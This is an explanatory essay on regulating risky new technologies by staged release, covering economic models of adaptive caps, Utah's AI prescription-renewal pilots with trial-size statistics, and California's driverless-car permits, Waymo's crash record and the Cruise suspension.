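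Harms that come suddenly, such as a pandemic or a market crash, make this problem worse. Each month without harm makes the firm more confident, so it keeps going until the disaster happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a cap, society's possible loss can in some cases grow without limit, even if the firm dislikes risk. A tax at a constant rate does not solve this, but a tax whose rate rises steeply enough can work like a cap.

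If the regulator can learn too, the cap should depend on the regulator's own beliefs, rising with good evidence and falling with bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, but many real sandboxes lack the essential part, which is the cap. The proposed SANDBOX Act, for instance, sets no maximum number of users. A cap also does little good if the regulator raises it whenever the firm sounds confident.

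In their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) again assume that a firm can expand but not retreat. Both expansion and the passage of time produce evidence, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. The best robust policy is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator sets a maximum scale at each date based on the evidence so far, and the firm may expand up to it. For AI prescribing, the limit might be 1,000 patients in the first quarter, then rise to 5,000 in the second if the results are good or stay at 1,000 if they are unclear.

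The limit is robust to different ways of learning and to firms' different attitudes to gain and loss. It is the path a regulator would choose if it ran the technology directly, using only public evidence. A firm with extra information may go more slowly than the limit, perhaps because it has seen a warning sign or expects better evidence soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, on average, such restraint never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had made the decisions itself.

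They also prove that the speed limit is "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator never has reason to abandon it partway for a better plan. By contrast, suppose a regulator promises to hold a prescribing trial at 10,000 patients for three years, whatever happens. If strong evidence of safety arrives after one year, keeping the promise would deny patients a good service, so the regulator will want to break it. A firm that expects this will not believe the promise. Under an adaptive limit, the regulator already does what the evidence supports at each date. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust in this sense.

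Politics can still change the limit. The regulator in the model always has the same goals, but a new government or a determined lobby can change a real agency's. The proof also covers only firms that lose something when society does. A firm that profited from harm would expand to the limit every time, so the only protection would be the regulator's own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

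### Which assumptions can be checked

The models are more compatible than their conclusions make them seem, because each describes a different kind of harm and a different regulator. A regulator choosing among them needs to find out which one fits the technology.

| Model | Source of the evidence | Best policy | What a regulator would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time, whatever the amount of use | Keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for longest | Whether research can find the harm without wider use |
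| Gans | Use, in proportion to its scale | All or nothing if use is reversible; often partial use if not | Whether people can go back to the old technology |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, with the first users teaching most | A test when the risk is high, then release or withdrawal | Whether the testers resemble later users |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | A cap that moves with the regulator's evidence | Whether the regulator can measure and limit the scale of use |

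For each possible harm, a regulator can often check where the evidence would come from. For example, doctors can test a prescribing system on old patient records and look for dangerous drug interactions in its answers before any patient receives a tablet. A state that skips this step takes an unnecessary risk. But old records cannot show how patients will adapt to the system once they use it, and a ban produces no evidence about that, however long it lasts.

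Regulators also learn nothing by waiting unless somebody does the research. Fisher and Hanemann stress that information is seldom free and usually requires a separate programme that someone has to plan and pay for. They add that a plan to develop a site may prompt people to study it. A ban could have the opposite effect if companies stop funding studies of a product they cannot sell. A government that defends a moratorium as time to learn should therefore be able to name the studies under way and the results that would lead it to lift the moratorium.

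Discovering the harm from asbestos required both use and waiting, because mesothelioma appears decades after people breathe the dust. Exposing ten times as many workers in the 1920s would not have produced the first cases much sooner. When a harm is this slow to appear, a regulator learns most by following early users for a long time, and expanding use in the meantime adds victims faster than it adds knowledge. In Gans's two-period model, full use always reveals the harm before the second period begins, so the model doesn't cover this case.

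Reversibility is easier to test than to predict. A state could switch off a prescribing system for a week in one county and see whether patients still got their medicines. It could also count how many doctors in the area were still taking patients, and repeat both checks before each expansion. A good result would apply only to the scale of the test because, as Collingridge argued, a technology becomes harder to control as its use spreads.

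The remaining numbers are mostly guesses. Nobody can verify a 20% probability of disaster from a technology that has not yet caused one, or the damage it would do over the following century. The fixed cut-offs in these models are therefore poor guides to policy. A regulator who is unsure whether *μ* is 10% or 40% could use the table to justify anything from a full launch to a ban. The robust policies need less information about the firm, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator still needs a starting estimate of the danger to set the first cap.

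## What a small trial can reveal: AI prescriptions in Utah

A trial on a few hundred people will usually expose a fault that affects one user in fifty but miss one that affects one in five thousand. Under the plan for Utah's first trial of AI prescribing, doctors would approve every prescription in advance for only the first 250 patients. That number largely determines which dangers would appear while a doctor could still stop them.

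### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system renews prescriptions for 250 patients and none of them is seriously harmed. The system might be harmless, or the patients might have been lucky. If each patient independently has the same chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that none of *n* patients is seriously harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject luck as an explanation when its chance is below 5%, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

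Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and they call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The bound is 1.2% after 250 cases without serious harm and 0.6% after 500. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 cases without serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 patients.

The bound is the highest rate of harm that the trial has not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. The table also gives the chance of observing no harm from a dangerous system in a trial of each size.

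| Patients, none seriously harmed | 95% upper bound | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | Under 1% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Almost none | 29% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none | Almost none | 5% |

A trial of 250 patients is therefore a good test for frequent faults, but it would probably not reveal a danger of 1 in 1,000. Such a danger would matter a great deal in a popular service. The founders of Doctronic, the company in Utah's trial, thought tens of thousands of people in the state might use the system in its first year, according to Fortune (2026). Among 30,000 patients, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 30 serious harms, and a rate of 1.2% would mean 360.

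All of this assumes that somebody notices every serious harm, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the system stays the same, none of which is guaranteed in Utah.

### The Doctronic pilot

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) says it began in December 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The agreement suspends certain state licensing rules. It runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

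A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy labelled as coming from an AI system. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, a doctor takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

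The signed list contains 192 medicines, including vitamin supplements, contraceptives, antidepressants, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Clinical experts consulted by the state had several riskier medicines removed before launch.

The agreement sets out three stages of review.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
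|---|---|---|
| Phase one | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Phase two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Phase three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The conditions for moving from one phase to the next are vaguer. In phase one, the company must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds the number of patients and pharmacists who ask for a doctor. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so the trial could move to phase two whether doctors agreed with the AI 70% or 99% of the time.

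State officials later required Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The 250 patients are therefore a minimum amount of evidence, and officials must judge whether the results are good enough to proceed. Their power to stop the pilot is much clearer, since the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but nobody has said in advance which results would lead it to do so.

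Spreading 250 patients over 192 medicines also leaves very few on most of the medicines. Suppose ten of the first 250 take a blood thinner and none has serious bleeding. The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious bleeding among such patients is about 26% (using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for so small a group). The other 240 patients take medicines such as antihistamines and blood-pressure tablets, so even if none of them is harmed, they provide little evidence about the blood thinner's bleeding risk.

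Fortune reported a stricter condition, that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The signed list has nine categories, so doctors would review 2,250 cases, giving a separate 1.2% bound for each category. The agreement refers only to the first 250 patients overall.

Phase three relies on sampling, which finds common errors more easily than rare ones. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000. A 5% sample would miss all ten of that month's dangerous renewals about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time. After three months of 5% samples, there would still be about a one in five chance that all 30 had been missed.

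### Results from the first five months

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Where doctors disagreed with the system, the company rated the danger as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

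In May the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the same percentages. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the system's decisions. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. The reviewers considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

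Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there had been 250 requests, the system would have recommended renewal in 180. The first reviewer would have agreed with about 164 of these and asked for more information in 16. Of the 70 referrals, about 48 would have been appropriate and 22 overcautious. Across renewals and referrals together, doctors agreed with the system in about 85% of requests.

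*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on economist Alex Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, reported a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians agreeing with 97% of the recommended renewals. The post called the review "very reasonable".

The second physician looked only at cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If two doctors each independently approved 91% of cases, 99% of cases would have at least one approval, but only 83% would have both. The 97% figure is useful mainly for showing that in the other 3% of cases, two of the company's own doctors thought the system had too little information to renew the prescription.

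A fairer comparison accounts for how often doctors disagree with each other. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, since a program can't agree with every doctor when the doctors themselves disagree.

### Why agreement with a doctor is not a health outcome

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer, but the AI never asks about it and the patient doesn't mention it. The doctor sees no problem in the record and approves the renewal. This counts as agreement between the doctor and the AI, but the patient then bleeds from the ulcer. An examination or a full medical record might have revealed the ulcer, but the doctor had neither.

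The rate of agreement also depends on what the researchers compare. Before the pilot, Doctronic's founders and colleagues tested the system on 500 urgent-care consultations. Its first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Neither figure measures whether the patients recovered. The test also covered only urgent-care patients, whose problems differ from those of people renewing long-term medicines.

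The state also planned to track adherence, safety and cost, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Comparing patients who choose the AI service with those who renew in the usual way could mislead, because the first group may be healthier or have worse access to doctors. Offering the service to a random half of applicants would make the comparison much more reliable.

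The absence of serious incidents in phase one is also hard to interpret because a doctor could stop each bad renewal. Suppose the system alone would make a dangerous error in 1 renewal in 100, and doctors catch nine out of ten of those errors. Only 1 patient in 1,000 would receive a dangerous renewal, and there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 did. Once doctors stopped reviewing renewals in advance, the rate would rise tenfold. The rule of three would still give a valid bound of 1.2% in phase one, but only for the doctor and the system working together.

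The errors that doctors catch are better evidence about the program, although doctors may catch fewer as the trial goes on. After seeing hundreds of sound recommendations, they may start to approve new ones without much thought. The company could measure this by mixing in test cases with known dangers, or by asking doctors to decide before they see the program's answer.

### The physicians' objections and the state's replies

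On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or new interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, it said, patients might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

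The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the data. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and officials complained that those members had acted outside a public meeting.

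This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a doctor was still checking each prescription. It did not address the board's worry about renewals without a doctor's prior approval, which the later phases were meant to allow. It also left open who would judge the evidence. The Associated Press reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. By then the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

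The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board on 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently, and it warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Before any move to autonomous renewals, it wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for underserved patients. These concerns are partly addressed in the state's slides, which describe the system's mistakes as mostly overcautious and the disagreements as generally low in risk, but those findings came from cases that the company's doctors had reviewed.

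#### The dispute over medical records

Some critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but it may not show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) agreed that a full record would support better decisions, but asked how often doctors and pharmacists have one.

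Doctors covering for colleagues often approve long queues of renewals with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The office argued that a strict requirement would hold AI to a higher standard than these services. The requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

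The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also treats long-term illness, for which past test results matter most. The office nevertheless recommended a middle course, in which Doctronic would urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would record why some declined.

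It justified this partly by saying that the list of medicines already excluded those for which recent clinical data mattered most. Yet the same memorandum proposed new checks for medicines still on the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would need current laboratory results and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days, and their first supply would be limited to 30 days. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the original list had already excluded the medicines that most needed recent data.

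The Utah trial also shows that a trial can improve a system without any patient being harmed. Doctors and pharmacists objected to particular medicines based on what they already knew, and the state proposed changes within weeks. Counting injuries among the first 250 patients probably would not have revealed the danger of flecainide, because so few of them would have been taking it.

#### Outside evaluators

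When the pilot began, nobody had planned an independent evaluation, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford summary of a commentary in a medical journal. The state has since commissioned one and arranged for a third party to check the data that Doctronic reports. An outside evaluator can find out whether the company has left out bad cases or rated them too leniently. But the evaluator will still learn less from 250 patients than from 30,000, and can't observe how the system performs on its own while doctors still approve every renewal.

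### Four pilots by October 2026

By October 2026, Utah had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state was also asking the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may not handle antipsychotics or controlled substances such as benzodiazepines, and it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. The first stage covers 250 requests. A patient can make several, so the requests may come from far fewer than 250 people, and their results will not be fully independent.

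Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing initial prescriptions. It treats acne and can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

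If no patient is seriously harmed, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 3% at Nolla's first gate and 0.6% at its second. A 3% risk of serious bleeding would be intolerable, but serious harm from an acne cream is much less likely to begin with, so a smaller trial may be enough. Nolla's 100 patients also share one condition and a few treatments, so they may reveal more about how the system performs its usual task than 250 patients spread across 192 medicines would.

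The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic agreement. Nolla's 12 months begin when the product becomes available, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, more than a month before its first patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides from the start for state-vetted auditors, who can use anonymised patient data to check Nolla's statistics.

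### Harms that a small trial would miss

A small increase in a harm that is already common is hard to detect. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain illness go into hospital each year, and AI renewals raise this to 6%. Among 250 patients, that means about 15 admissions instead of 12 or 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 8,100 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The rule of three doesn't help, because some admissions are expected even without AI renewals.

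Other harms, such as the medical board's example of outdated treatment, take longer to appear than the trial lasts. A patient might renew the same blood-pressure tablets every 90 days while slowly losing kidney function, and each renewal could look reasonable at the time. As with asbestos, only years of follow-up would reveal the harm, and the agreement might have expired by then.

Small losses can also accumulate. Doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to bring patients in, and they check for other problems during the visit. If each skipped visit had a 1 in 500 chance of leaving a serious condition undiscovered, ten skipped visits would carry a risk of about 2%. Doctronic's agreement limits this danger by capping the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician. A few months of renewals can't show whether the cap is low enough.

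Some effects depend on how many people use the system. Doctors have no reason to change how they work for 250 users, but if there were 250,000, some practices might stop offering routine renewals, and patients might tell each other which answers get a prescription approved. The weaknesses the outside testers found would then matter more, because more people would have a reason to exploit them.

Wide use also makes it riskier to assume that cases are independent. A faulty update or an outdated drug database could affect everyone who renews a prescription that day, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. If such a failure happens once every two years, a five-month trial will probably miss it, however many patients take part. Counting the months and updates the system has been through is therefore more useful for judging this risk than counting patients.

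Updates to the AI can make earlier trial results less relevant. The Doctronic agreement allows regular changes to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and lets the company use patients' results to train the AI. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines after doctors found some of its referrals overcautious. Those referrals made up about 9% of all requests. If the company tuned the system to approve all of them, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The earlier agreement rate would not apply to the new approvals, because they would be the cases in which the old version had the lowest confidence.

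Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, calls a related danger "scope creep". She warned, according to TechTarget, that once people accept an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. The state's slides list model drift, a change in an AI system's performance over time, among the things long-term oversight should assess.

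One safeguard would be to run each new version on the stored cases from earlier phases and have doctors examine every decision that changed. This would take little effort and catch many faults, but a new version might ask patients different questions, and the stored cases wouldn't include answers to them. Restarting the count of 250 patients after every update would give better evidence, but a company that updated its software each month might never reach phase two. The state could instead require a restart only when an update changes more than a set share of past decisions or adds a new class of medicine.

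## Driverless cars: release city by city

Companies have tested self-driving cars on California's roads under state permits since 2014, so driverless taxis have a much longer record of staged release than AI prescribing. They are also easier to confine, because software can keep them inside a mapped area, and a crash is easier to notice than a bad prescription. But many of the people at risk are pedestrians and other drivers, who are part of the trial only because they happen to be on the street.

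### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber and limousines, decides whether the car may carry passengers.

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a trained employee at the wheel, ready to take over |
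| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars for public use |
| Passenger pilot | CPUC | Give free rides |
| Passenger deployment | CPUC | Charge for rides |

In December 2019, 65 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California, but only Waymo, Google's sister company, could test them without a driver aboard (Streetsblog California, *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads*, 2019).

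A permit can also limit where, when and how the cars drive. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The CPUC lifted the limits on area and hours in August 2023, when it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the whole city at any hour.

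Use can grow quickly within such limits. According to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. That is nearly a 200-fold increase in two years, whereas a drug trial typically grows about tenfold from one phase to the next.

Driving can also become harder as the service area expands. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a study of one company's start in San Francisco. Its early test areas had fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars spent more time in dense districts, and human drivers on the same routes would be expected to have a crash rate over 30% above the county average. Good results from the early areas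 would therefore have been a poor guide to how the cars would perform across the whole city.

California tightened its rules in April 2026. A company must now complete at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before moving to the next (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). This is a weak test of safety. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at 60 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates is about 3.8, so the car could still be 16 times as dangerous. In the phase with a safety driver, the result also partly reflects that person's skill, much as doctors' approval affected the early results in Utah.

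The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The evidence can come from simulations and test tracks as well as road miles, but the company writes the case itself. The legal standard is also loose. The car must not pose an "unreasonable risk", and the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define this term.

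### How many miles would prove a car safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

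That assumes nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show that its rate is lower. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

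Only a large fleet of driverless cars could produce the road-test evidence that they cause fewer deaths, so banning the cars until that evidence exists would prevent anyone from collecting it. Kalra and Paddock recommended developing other ways to test the cars, along with rules designed to change as evidence arrives.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with Waymo's estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are approximate.

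| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

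Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% range for a count of three extends up to about nine crashes, and even nine would be a reduction of around 85%.

The company counts its own crashes, including those that other drivers caused, using the reports required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

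Waymo's researchers designed this comparison, though they have published the method in peer-reviewed papers and the company releases the data. Teoh and colleagues did a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

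IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but that isn't directly comparable with the IIHS figure, which includes crashes without injuries and compares Waymo with drivers across the whole surrounding urban area, where the streets are probably easier to drive than in the city itself.

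Robotaxis between fares have no occupants who could be injured, which also affects the comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's record, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags opened also fell by 82%.

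The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall, so the age of the cars seems to matter little. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would show a smaller advantage for Waymo, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

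There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets. Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths, so it does not report them separately. The injury figures also exclude freeways and include almost no driving in snow. Researchers cannot calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage.

### The Cruise suspension

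Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until late 2023. When the CPUC voted on 10 August 2023 to let both companies charge for rides at any hour, city officials objected that stalled driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car with a passenger aboard collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

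On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over to the kerb, as it would after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet, which probably made her injuries worse.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. Cruise also left it out of a written report to NHTSA, and in 2024 admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false.

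The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

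Staging limited the damage. Cruise had a few hundred cars on the road instead of hundreds of thousands, and the state could withdraw them at once because hardly anyone depended on them. Waymo's service continued. But a small trial could easily have missed the fault, since it took a rare sequence of events to reveal it.

But the staged release failed to inform the regulator. The state had widened the service in August without setting a crash rate that Cruise had to meet, and had to shrink it again eight days later. The DMV then took 11 days to obtain a video that the company had from the start. The state also had no rule for when a serious injury should halt the service, so it is hard to say whether the collision alone would have led to a suspension if Cruise had described it fully.

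The crash statistics could not have shown whether Cruise was safe either. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported 35% of Cruise's crashes to the police, compared with 18% to 19% of other companies' crashes. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, or it may have recorded fewer trivial ones. Without comparable mileage data, they could not calculate its crash rate. California's 2026 rules now require companies to report the miles they drive, along with system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

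Data from the company still needs checking. Jang used an AI model to determine, from the companies' written accounts of crashes, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The model's answer matched in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's framing of the crash. A busy official reading the same accounts could make the same mistake, so a regulator should be able to obtain the recordings directly after any serious crash.

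### Recalls and the freeway ban

California responded more narrowly when Waymo had trouble on freeways in 2026, banning its cars only from state freeways. In June the company had recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. On 5 November three of its cars still entered a closed stretch of Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

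California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in every other market. Later that month it issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

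This is closer to how a staged trial should work. The DMV withdrew permission for one kind of use and left the city service running, and it acted on near misses without waiting for a car to hit a road worker. Waymo's good record on city streets was no reason to delay, because it provides almost no evidence about safety on freeways.

The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)), so testing with a safety driver is still an obvious way to check the repair. The DMV could, for example, require 3,000 approaches to closed lanes without a wrong entry. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 1 in 1,000.

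Such a check would be worthwhile, because Waymo's updates have not always worked. In late 2025 the company changed its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that repair, covering 2,895 cars, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). A company can update every car overnight, as supporters of permitting first rightly say, but it may take a year to find out that the update didn't solve the problem.

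### Lives lost by waiting

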